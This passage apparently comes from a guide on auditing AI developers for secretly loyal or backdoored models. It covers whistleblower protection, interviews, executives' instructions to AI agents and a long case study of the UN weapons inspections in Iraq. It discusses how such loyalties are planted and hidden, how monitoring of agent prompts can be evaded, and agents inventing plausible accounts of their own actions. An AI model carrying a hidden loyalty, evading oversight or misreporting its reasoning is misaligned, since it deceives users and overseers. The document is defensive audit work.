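The contract or order for the audit could also require the company to get the appointing body's consent, for two years, say, before dismissing or demoting any of the 40 interviewees or cancelling their shares. Covering all 40 avoids identifying the source. The appointing body could still consent to dismissing an engineer who turned out to be guilty.

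Rewards might persuade more people to speak. ACFE found that frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that rewarded whistleblowers and 12 months at those that did not, although the median loss was only 7 per cent lower at those offering rewards. Organisations that offer rewards probably differ in other ways too. A reward gives people a reason to exaggerate, so the auditor should pay only for evidence that proves accurate, and tell the body judging the case about the payment.

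### Exit agreements

Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, but they may have signed a promise to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused even though he expected to lose about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

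Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature. He may have signed them without reading that part, so an auditor would want to ask who drafted the terms and who explained them to him.

Within days, OpenAI said it would not cancel vested shares and was removing the non-disparagement terms from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from existing non-disparagement promises, unless the promises were mutual. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from talking to regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but it would not necessarily protect someone who spoke to a private auditor.

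The company should therefore sign a release before the interviews begin. The release should free current and former employees and contractors from any confidentiality or non-disparagement promise that would prevent them from answering the auditor. It should also protect their vested shares and their right to take part in company share sales, since shares in a private company are of little use to someone who cannot sell them. The auditor should send the release directly to former employees, because the company may not have their current addresses and may not try hard to find them.

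### When each engineer saw a harmless part

Engineers can help to build a secret loyalty without knowing it. The table shows how four people might have contributed to the accounting batch.

| Person | What they did | What they thought it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Wrote a prompt for an adviser who admires certain companies | A demonstration for customers |
| Data engineer | Used the prompt to generate 12,000 answers | Filling a shortage of finance examples |
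| Head of rating | Told raters to prefer firm recommendations | Making answers less vague |
| Release engineer | Added the batch without the usual review | Meeting a deadline from the chief executive's office |

If the auditor asked these people whether they had seen any misconduct, all four could honestly say no. The auditor will learn more by asking what each person received, what they changed, who they passed their work to and who set the deadline. Putting the answers in order may show that the list of companies and the deadline came from the same office. It may instead show that they came from different people who never spoke to each other, which would make an accident more likely.

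The auditor should build this timeline without showing it to the witnesses. An engineer who sees the whole pattern may start to remember an ordinary request as sinister, and may tell colleagues what the auditor suspects.

### False accusations

Some accusations will be wrong. A witness may hold a grudge, want a reward or be covering up their own part in the wrongdoing. An honest witness can also misinterpret a joke, or repeat a rumour so often that it feels like a memory. The auditor should ask how each witness knows what they claim, separate what they saw from what they heard, and count people who heard a story from the same colleague as one source.

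The person accused should learn the specific allegation, see as much of the evidence as possible and have time to answer with a lawyer's help. Individuals need the same chance to correct errors that Brundage and colleagues want for companies. The auditor should investigate any innocent explanation as thoroughly as the accusation, including by interviewing witnesses the accused suggests.

Giving the suspect a chance to answer an allegation can conflict with the promise to protect a source. The auditor can often avoid this by questioning the suspect about a document instead of a witness's statement. For example, the auditor can ask about a calendar invitation without revealing who described the meeting. If the allegation depends entirely on one person whose identity the auditor cannot disclose, the suspect has no fair chance to challenge it. The auditor should then keep investigating, but should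 not publish a finding against a named person on that evidence alone. This rule may let a guilty executive escape, but without it a false accusation from one anonymous source could end an innocent person's career.

### Orders given to AI agents

When AI agents do the work, auditors may have few engineers to interview. An executive who once needed a prompt writer, a data engineer and a release engineer might need only an agent with the right permissions. The executive's instructions to the agent then become some of the best evidence of intent.

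Courts have already dealt with chatbot conversations as evidence. In 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled against Krafton, a South Korean games company, in a dispute over a payment of up to $250 million to the former owners of the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. The judge described how Krafton's chief executive had consulted ChatGPT about ways to avoid the payment. The same year Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude about his own case were not privileged. That defendant had used Claude on his own initiative, so a court might rule differently on work that a company's lawyers had told an agent to do.

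Banerjee argues that defenders only need to monitor what people type to AI systems, because anyone installing a secret loyalty will probably have an automated researcher do the technical work. The attacker would then have to explain the task in ordinary language, in enough detail for the agent to carry it out. Monitors could read those messages even if the agents' own reasoning became too sophisticated for people to follow.

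This is a good argument for keeping the messages, especially once there are named suspects. Suppose five executives each sent agents 50 messages on each of 125 working days. One person spending 20 seconds on each message could read all 31,250 in about 174 hours. If all 5,000 employees of a company sent messages at the same rate, monitoring them would involve 31.25 million messages. A screen that wrongly flagged one message in a thousand would produce about 31,250 false alarms, as many as the total number of messages the five executives sent.

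The messages would not be enough on their own, because the executive could use a rented machine, a freely available model or an account with logging turned off. Monitored systems also have gaps. Rein and Kaufman found several vulnerabilities when they tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The people who read the alerts may report to the suspect.

The instruction may also look like an ordinary request for fairness to the leadership, and a capable agent might infer what the executive wants from earlier conversations. An executive could spread a more specific plan over months, or ask an assistant to type it. A model that is already loyal could pass its loyalty to its successor without new human instructions. Banerjee also assumes that attackers will rely on agents, but a few trusted engineers could still do the work themselves.

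The auditor can test an ambiguous instruction by giving it to the same version of the agent perhaps 20 times, in an isolated copy of the system with the same files and permissions. If the agent produces biased training data nearly every time, the instruction probably explains the result. If it does so only once, the auditor should look for other messages or a change to the agent. Asking the agent why it acted that way is less useful, because it may have no record of the original task and can make up a plausible explanation.

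Even if the executive misled the agent about the purpose, some people may have noticed something. Somebody gave the agent its permissions, paid for its computing time, received its error messages or wondered why it was changing the dataset. These people are worth interviewing, but there may be only two of them, in which case careful wording won't hide which one spoke. The auditor should warn them of this before asking any questions, and try to prove the case from the logs.

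## Inspecting an organisation that conceals: the UN in Iraq

There appears to be no published account of a long audit in which an AI company's leaders organised the concealment, but there are detailed accounts of a government doing this during weapons inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors spent more than seven years checking Iraq's statements about its weapons, while Saddam Hussein's government hid documents, moved equipment and told scientists what to say. The inspectors exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly on the argument that it still had banned weapons, but Iraq had destroyed them long before.

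### Powers and methods

In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and its material for nuclear weapons. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for the chemical, biological and missile work, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the nuclear work. An embargo on Iraqi oil would continue until Iraq complied. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 and inspected Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003.

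The system relied on Iraq to make an honest declaration, which inspectors would then check. Iraq instead held back about two-thirds of its operational missiles, more than half of its chemical weapons and all of its biological weapons. The inspectors therefore had to write their own history of the programmes, using documents, interviews and defectors' reports, and test it against what they found in inspections. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, points out that they did not try to search the whole country.

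The table lists their main methods, with a success and a failure for each. Most of the examples come from UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* (2007).

| Method | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Required declarations | Gave inspectors specific statements to test | The early ones were false or incomplete |
| Material balance (comparing what Iraq acquired with what it used, destroyed or still had) | Exposed 17 tonnes of missing bacterial growth media | Iraq made its missile totals agree by overstating how many it had destroyed |
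| Unannounced visits | Inspectors photographed hidden nuclear equipment in 1991 | Iraq had four months to clean its main biological factory before the first visit |
| Seizing documents | More than half a million pages from a farm in 1995 | Some papers were forgeries, and inspectors lost some of their own files |
| Records from abroad | Suppliers confirmed orders that Iraq denied | Some governments and companies withheld information |
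| Cameras and tags | Caught staff using missile machinery that UNSCOM had ordered them to stop using | Iraq often avoided using equipment that a camera could see |
| Interviews | Revealed gaps in Iraq's account of the nerve agent VX | Inspectors asked vague questions, and their notes of the same interview differed |
| Laboratory samples | Found traces of VX on production equipment | Inspectors verified some warhead fragments in 1992 but did not sample them thoroughly until 1998 |

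These methods worked best together. In 1991 Iraq said its work on VX had been limited to laboratory research. Purchase records then showed that it had bought large amounts of the necessary chemicals, which former suppliers helped to confirm. Searches turned up some documents, scientists' answers left gaps, defectors described work on putting VX into weapons, and laboratories found VX breakdown products. In 1996 Iraq declared it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* (2005).

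### The confrontations of 1991

The IAEA's inspectors got their first major result through surprise and persistence. In late June 1991, a team under the American inspector David Kay spent several days trying to enter a military site near Baghdad, and by the time it got in, the equipment it wanted to see had gone. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another site, near Fallujah. While guards held the inspectors at the gate, trucks drove out of another exit. Inspectors chased the trucks and photographed their loads despite warning shots from Iraqi soldiers. The photographs showed parts of calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. Iraq admitted to an enrichment programme the following month.

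In September, Kay's team found papers in Baghdad describing work on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of them back by force. The next day, at another building, the officials refused to let the inspectors leave with the documents and photographs they had collected. The team stayed in the car park for four days, giving interviews to journalists by satellite telephone, until Security Council pressure persuaded Iraq to let the inspectors leave with the material.

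The calutron affair seems to have convinced Iraq's leaders that they could not hide everything. In July 1991 they destroyed many of their undeclared weapons without inspectors present, and they did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. This violated Resolution 687, which required international supervision of the destruction, and left Iraq without good evidence that it had disarmed.

UNSCOM was slower to understand the biological programme. In May 1991, Iraq declared a factory at Al Hakam as a plant for vaccines and for protein made by micro-organisms. Inspectors first visited in September, after staff had had time to decontaminate, paint and plaster it. UNMOVIC later compared two documents from that visit. The team's debriefing report called the factory "highly suspicious". The executive summary of the main inspection report found "absolutely no evidence" that it had taken part in a weapons programme,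 though it mentioned concerns that the factory might be part of one. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but the summary left out most of the other inspectors' doubts, and UNMOVIC thought its wording probably influenced what UNSCOM did next.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Growth media are nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a weapons factory can use tonnes to make anthrax or botulinum toxin. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, recounts that in autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed what it knew about the biological programme and tried to draw up a material balance of the growth media and equipment that Iraq had acquired. A supporting government had supplied useful information about the imports.

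In April 1995, UNSCOM reported in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) that an Iraqi import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted them at least 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five.

UNSCOM found about 22 tonnes in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Even if hospitals had relied entirely on this purchase from 1988 to 1994, they would have used at most 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 tonnes, so more than 15 tonnes would still be unexplained.

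Iraq described the purchase as a one-off mistake. It said that it had sent the missing media to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. Several facts made this hard to believe:

- The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, but it spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy packets of a kilogram or less.
- The agency had not bought the types that hospitals used most often.
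- Iraq said that none had gone to hospitals in areas without riots, such as the Baghdad region.
- Nobody had sent replacements to the hospitals that supposedly lost their supplies, although tonnes of the same media were still in storage.
- The health ministry had continued to place its own small orders, including one for kilograms of two media only months after the agency bought 2¼ tonnes of them.
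- UNSCOM had information about more purchases in 1989 and 1990.

Iraq also produced documents that appeared to record deliveries to the health ministry, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

An auditor could have checked most of these points without knowing how to make anthrax. The points disproved Iraq's explanation but did not show what had happened to the missing media. UNSCOM concluded only that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of it to make biological agents. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made such agents as part of an offensive programme, but still denied putting them into weapons.

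Publishing the figures may also have helped Iraq tailor its account. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures in its July draft declaration to account for the missing media. An auditor who finds that a company cannot account for some of its computing time should therefore ask for an explanation before revealing how much is missing.

### Hussein Kamel and the chicken farm

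UNSCOM's October report, another *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), describes what happened next. On 4 August Iraq submitted what it called a full declaration of its biological programme. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, left for Jordan, which gave him asylum. Iraq then withdrew the declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

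Officials said Kamel had hidden all this without the country's senior leaders knowing. On 20 August Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's chairman, complained publicly that Iraq had handed over no documents to support its new account. Shortly afterwards an Iraqi general suggested that Ekéus visit Kamel's farm on his way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, Ekéus's team found boxes containing more than half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks, photographs and weapons parts.

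Iraq found it convenient to blame a man who had just fled, but its officials then admitted that in 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their most important documents and give them to the special security organisations. The boxes also contained nothing from the military industry's headquarters or the defence ministry's archives. If a technology chief leaves an AI company during an audit and the remaining executives produce a convincing set of files from that person's office, the auditor should ask who chose the files and who else received the same orders.

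Kamel told UN inspectors in Jordan that he had ordered the destruction of all of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The notes of that conversation became public in 2003. American officials often cited his defection as evidence of how much inspectors could miss, but rarely mentioned this part of his account.

Kamel's defection also showed how badly UNSCOM had misjudged Iraq. In June 1995 UNSCOM had reported that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest that Iraq was trying to hide banned weapons, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. Four months later it had to withdraw much of its accounting. For example, Iraq had declared that it destroyed 89 missiles in 1991, but it had destroyed only 83. UNSCOM concluded that Iraq had inflated the figure to hide undeclared tests and its attempts to build its own missiles.

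After that, UNSCOM trusted very little that Iraq said, and sometimes overestimated what Iraq had achieved. In the October report it calculated that Iraq had enough of two precursor chemicals to make more than 400 tonnes of VX, and concluded that Iraq had solved the problem of storing it. UNMOVIC later assessed that Iraq's VX decomposed within days or weeks and that attempts to stabilise it had reportedly failed. Money and equipment had not made up for a shortage of experienced engineers. Similarly, an AI company may have had the data, staff and computing power to build a secretly loyal model but failed, or never tried.

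### Palaces and spies

From 1996 UNSCOM tried to investigate the concealment itself, which meant visiting the security organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. Iraq delayed or refused many of these visits, citing national security and sovereignty. In autumn 1997 it expelled the American inspectors, and the dispute soon centred on Saddam's palaces. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated access to eight "presidential sites", on condition that diplomats accompanied the inspectors. The inspectors found nothing prohibited there. Iraq stopped cooperating later that year, and the inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days.

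In early 1999 American newspapers reported that United States intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports showed the accusation was at least partly true. The bombing had also hit organisations responsible for Saddam's personal security. A government that expected an attack had good reason to keep inspectors out of those buildings, whether or not they held weapons.

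UNSCOM had depended on governments from the start. They lent and paid most of its staff, and the United States supplied a U-2 spy plane. Ekéus's memoir, *Iraq Disarmed* (2023), has a chapter called "Working with Israel". This help was often valuable, but as UNSCOM grew closer to particular governments, Iraq could dismiss its questions more easily and other countries found it harder to defend.

UNMOVIC tried to avoid the problem by employing its own staff and buying commercial satellite images. A single office received intelligence from governments, and UNMOVIC gave none in return. UNMOVIC acknowledged that some governments may have sent less intelligence as a result.

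### What Iraq could not account for

UNSCOM set out the main gaps in Iraq's account in a January 1999 report, which two ambassadors, Türk and van Walsum (1999), circulated with their *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* and Slovenia. Iraq said it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors had recently recovered a dozen such shells, and the agent inside was still 94 to 97 per cent pure, so the missing ones could have been usable. In July 1998, an Iraqi official had also taken from the chief inspector a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared.

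Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had prohibited items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, because the Security Council had made Iraq responsible for full disclosure and Iraq controlled most of the evidence. That rule was sensible as long as the records existed. Once Iraq had destroyed some records, it might have been unable to satisfy UNSCOM even by telling the truth. For example, Iraq excavated a site where it said it had destroyed R-400 biological bombs. UNMOVIC found that the remains supported Iraq's account, but it could not confirm how many bombs had been destroyed.

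A UN panel concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated", as the Arms Control Association notes. The panel also warned that important questions remained open and that Iraq might rebuild if inspectors stayed away. Because Iraq had disarmed in secret and refused to let the inspectors return, outsiders had little new evidence to judge whether it still had a small arsenal or none.

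### The return in 2002

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave the inspectors stronger powers, including the right to interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. In December Iraq submitted a declaration of more than 12,000 pages, in which UNMOVIC found little significant new information about banned weapons. A country without such weapons might have had little to add, but governments that expected Iraq to confess treated the lack of new information as further deception.

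In less than four months UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which inspectors had never visited before. It found no active chemical or biological programme, but it found that Al Samoud 2 missiles exceeded the permitted range and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. Inspectors also looked for the underground and mobile weapons laboratories that defectors and intelligence agencies had described, and found none. The IAEA established that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries.

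Private interviews were much harder to arrange. Many scientists refused to talk without an Iraqi official or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for private interviews, and ten had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The government may have told the others to refuse, but a scientist could also have wanted a witness or a tape to prove they had said nothing disloyal. Even those who knew of no weapons had reason to fear a meeting that Saddam's security services could not hear.

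By February 2003, Iraq had handed over the document about the bombs, and the discrepancy implied that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that month that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he did not rule it out. The British government had been less cautious in its dossier of September 2002. The government asserted that Iraq had continued to produce chemical and biological agents, and reported that Iraq was planning to conceal the evidence from inspectors. Anyone who accepted both statements could easily have taken an inspection that found nothing as a sign that Iraq had hidden the evidence.

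### What the invaders found

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004), a large American-led team, searched the country and questioned captured officials. It found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Soldiers later found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, all apparently made before 1991. Many were corroded, but some could still injure people who handled them.

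The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam hoped to rebuild some weapons programmes once sanctions ended. It was also troubled that Iraq had learned to make growth media in the 1990s, but found no direct evidence that anyone had used them to produce anthrax after 1991. The intention to resume a programme later and the ability to do so are both worrying, but a country can have both without having a weapon.

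UNMOVIC wrote in 2007 that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 seemed to have been accurate, with a few exceptions. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a panel of outside experts drawn from 13 members of the Security Council had at the time unanimously rejected an Iraqi biological declaration as incomplete and inaccurate. Both judgements could be right, since a declaration can be mostly true and still omit too much to be reliable.

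The inspectors had good reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had lied about its biological weapons for four years, forged documents and hidden an archive. But those lies were stronger evidence of weapons in 1991 than in 2003, because Iraq was partly concealing its past actions. Many people outside the inspectorates treated missing records and continuing obstruction as signs of a current arsenal, without asking how Iraq would have behaved if it had already destroyed its weapons.

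### Iraq's other reasons for obstruction

Saddam wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, to remain unsure whether Iraq still had chemical weapons. But he also wanted sanctions to end, and for that he had to convince the UN that he had none. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he surprised even some of his generals when he told them shortly before the war that Iraq had no such weapons. Until then, those generals could have given inspectors false information and still passed a lie detector test, because they believed it was true.

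Iraq also doubted that it would gain anything by being honest. UNMOVIC records Iraq's complaint that inspectors would always want more and that their work was a way to prolong sanctions. Iraq had some grounds for this doubt. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said her government disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations. A government has less reason to disclose anything if it expects to be punished regardless.

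Iraqi scientists also lied to the inspectors because they feared Saddam. In 2004 they admitted to the Survey Group that in 1991 they had destroyed bulk anthrax at a site Iraq had never declared, dumping it near one of his palaces. They had been afraid of what he would do if he found out. Their lie hid the destruction of the anthrax and left the UN with a discrepancy it could not resolve.

The same mixture of motives could exist in an AI company. An executive might obstruct an audit to hide an affair, an unlawful dismissal or a plan to sell the company. Engineers might lie about a deleted dataset because collecting it broke a privacy rule. An auditor who assumes that every lie protects a secret loyalty will sometimes search for one that does not exist.

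### Lessons for auditing a company

Records held by outsiders were hard for Iraq to control. UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers to the chemical, biological and missile programmes, and about 80 branches of foreign banks involved in the transactions. It recommends contacting important suppliers early. Suppliers can also reveal what a customer requested but did not receive. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent strains of anthrax, which Iraq denied. The auditor of an AI company should ask data suppliers about requests they rejected and quotations that led to no contract. For example, a firm that refused to write 10,000 answers praising the chief executive's investments may know more about the executive's intentions than the firm that eventually wrote them.

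Surprise inspections are as useful in an office as in a weapons factory, provided the auditor can copy the evidence before anyone disputes the right to take it. The auditor should also give some attention to activities that the company says do not exist. In its early years UNSCOM concentrated on missiles and chemical weapons, because Iraq had declared stocks of these that had to be destroyed. It put fewer resources into biological weapons because Iraq had declared none, and the biological programme stayed hidden for longer.

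Inspectors needed to talk to more than scientists and senior officials. In 1990 Iraq took over a vaccine plant at Dora to make botulinum toxin. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 judged it legitimate because they saw no change to its original design. The ordinary staff must have noticed new walls and a change in who paid their salaries, but UNMOVIC found that no inspector had questioned them. An AI company's office managers, payroll staff and technicians may know that a team moved to a locked room or began working for somebody else, even if they have never seen the team's data.

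UNSCOM also destroyed some evidence in its hurry to disarm Iraq. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of missiles and empty bombs without always recording serial numbers and markings. Some of the bombs turned out to have been meant for biological agents, and checking Iraq's missile figures later required a two-year excavation. If an AI company discovers a loyal model during an audit, it may offer to retrain or delete the model at once. The company should stop customers from using the model, but the auditor needs to preserve the weights, training data and live settings before anyone alters or deletes them.

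Auditors need protection from governments as well as from the company. An intelligence agency might want a developer's weights or its users' conversations for reasons unrelated to the audit. If the auditor hands them over, even innocent employees have a reason to stop talking to the auditor. UNMOVIC's practice of accepting tips from intelligence agencies and giving them nothing in return is a good starting point. A court could still order the auditor to disclose evidence, but the auditor should not volunteer it for purposes other than the audit.

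An innocent company should also have an agreed way to satisfy the auditor. UNMOVIC warned that requiring a country to prove a negative leads to "unending inspections". Before examining a gap, the auditor can state which records or tests would close it, and what could replace a record that is truly lost. For instance, if a company has deleted the history of a dataset, suppliers' copies and a controlled retraining test might answer the important questions. The auditor can ask for more if new evidence appears, but should not add conditions just because the company has met the old ones.

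### Where the comparison fails

No company auditor has the Security Council's authority. Iraq faced an oil embargo, air strikes and finally an invasion, and still obstructed the inspectors for years. UNMOVIC thought that even limited success depended on such pressure, and that Iraq took advantage whenever the Council's members disagreed. But a company's engineers have more freedom than Iraqi scientists did. They can resign, hire lawyers or talk to journalists without fearing for their lives. Access to people could therefore be more productive in a company than it was in Iraq.

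Weapons programmes also leave physical traces. Laboratories found breakdown products of VX years after Iraq had made it. Disinfectant had made samples from the early inspections hard to analyse, but as techniques improved they tested positive for Iraq's anthrax strain. But a securely erased file may leave nothing on the disk to recover, even with better techniques ten years later. An auditor would have to find another copy, a surviving log or a witness.

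Material balance is also less reliable for files, because copying a file does not use it up. If Iraq put 17 tonnes of growth media into fermenters, they could not still be in the warehouse. But an engineer can copy a checkpoint, train the copy to be loyal and leave the original where the auditor expects it. Compute accounting is a closer counterpart to material balance than an inventory of files, since a chip running one job at full capacity cannot run another at the same time.

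The inspectors also faced a simpler legal question than an auditor of an AI developer does. Resolution 687 banned Iraq from having any biological weapons, so a bomb filled with anthrax was a violation whatever Iraq intended. A company may lawfully train a model on answers that praise its products or its chief executive, so the auditor has to show that somebody meant to create a loyalty and hide it.

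Finally, the inspectors in the 1990s had years to work, and UNSCOM needed more than four of them to get Iraq to admit that it had filled weapons with biological agents. In that time, an AI company might release several models and train each one partly on the output of the last. By the time an auditor obtained a similar admission, the original model could be out of use while its loyalty survived in a successor that nobody had thought to audit.

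## Judging the evidence and reporting a finding

By the end of fieldwork, an auditor may have test results, suspicious training data, access logs and 40 sets of interview notes, some of which conflict. The weight of each piece of evidence depends largely on who could have tampered with it.

### Which sources are independent

Suppose the auditor's own tests show that a model recommends the chief executive's companies too often, and the auditor suspects that a batch of 12,000 answers about accounting software is the cause. The company's upload log, an approval form and an internal memo all indicate that a marketing team made the answers for a demonstration. But the administrators who run the systems holding these records report to the chief executive, and a single instruction could have led them to alter all three. Together, the three records deserve little more weight than one would alone.

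The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, says that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. It generally treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from internal sources alone, and evidence the auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A cloud provider's log is therefore most useful if the provider sends it directly to the auditor. If the company passes it on, the PCAOB lets the auditor test either whether the company has modified it or the company's controls over such information. An auditor who suspects the people in charge of those controls should test the log itself for changes.

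Control over a source matters most when its evidence clears the people who control it. If a log kept by the chief executive's staff shows the chief executive's account ordering the accounting answers, the staff had no obvious reason to invent the entry. The auditor should still consider whether a rival or an intruder planted it.

The IAASB's *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international standard on fraud in financial audits, notes that collusion can make false evidence seem persuasive. An auditor who finds a misstatement due to fraud must reconsider whether managers' statements and the evidence already gathered are reliable. Likewise, an AI auditor who finds one forged approval form should recheck everything else that came from the same office.

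The case is strongest when no single person could have faked all the evidence. The auditor might retrain an earlier checkpoint with and without the accounting answers to show that they cause the favouritism, and use a supplier's invoice to show who paid for them. The auditor might also ask an engineer why the company wanted the answers, but the engineer's account would not be enough by itself.

When pieces of evidence conflict, investigators need to find out why, rather than settle on a conclusion somewhere between them. If a log shows an upload from an engineer's account while the engineer was on a flight without internet access, the cause could be a scheduled job, a shared password or a stolen one. Each would lead investigators to different people.

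Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see the results. For example, the auditor could decide beforehand how large a gap in treatment between the chief executive's companies and their rivals would count as favouritism. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to accept weaker evidence against a suspect who has been rude and evasive.

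### Favouritism, intent and attribution

The auditor should answer three questions separately: whether the model favours a principal, whether somebody intended that, and who ordered it. The auditor may be able to prove that someone intended the loyalty but not which of several people ordered it.

There can also be strong evidence of intent but weak evidence of favouritism. Messages might show that a chief executive ordered engineers to build a secret loyalty into a model, while tests detect none. The engineers may have failed or refused, or the auditor may not have found the condition that activates the loyalty. The report should describe the attempt without claiming that it worked.

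The table gives evidence that would help to separate four explanations for a model's favouritism.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A leader ordered it | A request from the leader, dated before the change, that describes the intended effect; signs that the leader checked the result | The leader learned of the favouritism later and promptly had it fixed |
| A rogue employee did it | One person wrote the data, avoided review and misled their manager | Managers supplied staff, money or an exemption from review, knowing the purpose |
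| An outsider broke in | Stolen credentials, unfamiliar devices, malware or other traces of entry | The work took weeks of meetings and used the company's normal approval process |
| Training caused it by accident | The favouritism comes from ordinary data or a general scoring rule, and extends to other famous people | An instruction or selection rule singles out the principal's interests |

A model's loyalty to someone is weak evidence that they were responsible for it. An employee might add the loyalty to please the chief executive without being asked, and a rival might plant a clumsy one to disgrace the executive. A leader may also say something ambiguous, such as "Why is it always so hard on us?", which an ambitious subordinate treats as an order. The auditor should report the leader's exact words and what the leader did after seeing the result. If a leader discovers accidental favouritism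 and tells staff to preserve it in the next model, the loyalty is from then on deliberate.

Some of a company's explanations are easy to test. In 2025 Grok expressed scepticism about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change that had made Grok bring up South Africa. An auditor with the old model and prompts could ask Grok about the number killed, with and without that change. If the scepticism appeared both times, xAI's explanation would be wrong.

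### Applying this to Grok 4

Grok 4 tended to consult Elon Musk's views before giving an opinion. The Decoder reported that it did so on contentious subjects such as abortion and immigration, but not when a user asked about the best type of mango. Looking up Musk's opinions could advance his interests if the model then adopted those opinions, but the two are not quite the same.

The evidence favours an accident over intent, partly because Grok displayed its searches. Daily Herald's *Musk’s latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions* quotes the computer scientist Talia Ringer, who thought the model took a question about its own opinion as one about xAI's leadership. That would explain why Willison got a different kind of answer when he asked whom "one" should support, although a few trials are not enough to confirm it.

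xAI wrote that the behaviour was not its "desired policy", but that is another management representation, and the company had not published a system card. An auditor with only this evidence could report a tendency to consult Musk, probably accidental, and should not attribute it to anyone.

### What a refusal or a clean result is worth

Suppose 2 per cent of companies in similar circumstances have a secret loyalty that a leader ordered. Of 1,000 such companies, 20 are guilty and 980 are innocent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the guilty companies and 30 per cent of the innocent ones would refuse access to their training data. Then 16 guilty companies and 294 innocent ones refuse, and the probability that a company that refuses is guilty is

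16 ÷ (16 + 294) ≈ 5 per cent.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies allow an audit that catches half of real loyalties and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of innocent companies. Ten guilty companies and about 970 innocent ones get a clean result. The probability that a company with a clean result is guilty is

10 ÷ (10 + 970) ≈ 1 per cent.

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured how common such loyalties are or how often guilty and innocent companies refuse an audit. A different starting probability can change the result greatly. If credible testimony had already raised the probability of guilt to 20 per cent, the same refusal would raise it to 40 per cent.

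The same audit would flag ten guilty companies and about ten innocent ones, so a flagged company would have only about a 50% chance of being guilty. That is ample reason to investigate further, but not enough to accuse anyone publicly.

Auditors can make a refusal more informative by removing the honest reasons for it, for example by offering to use a secure facility and a clean team. If 80 per cent of guilty companies still refused but only 5 per cent of innocent ones did, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 2 to about 25 per cent.

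Auditors can easily overcount repeated refusals. A refusal is about 2.7 times (80 ÷ 30) as likely from a guilty company as from an innocent one. Five independent refusals would raise the probability of guilt from 2 to about 73 per cent. But if one cautious lawyer told the company to refuse everything, the five refusals reflect a single decision and raise the probability only to about 5 per cent.

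### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors have standard ways to report both errors and gaps in the evidence. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish version of ISA 705, sorts problems by whether the accounts are wrong or the auditor cannot tell if they are, and by how widely the problem affects the accounts.

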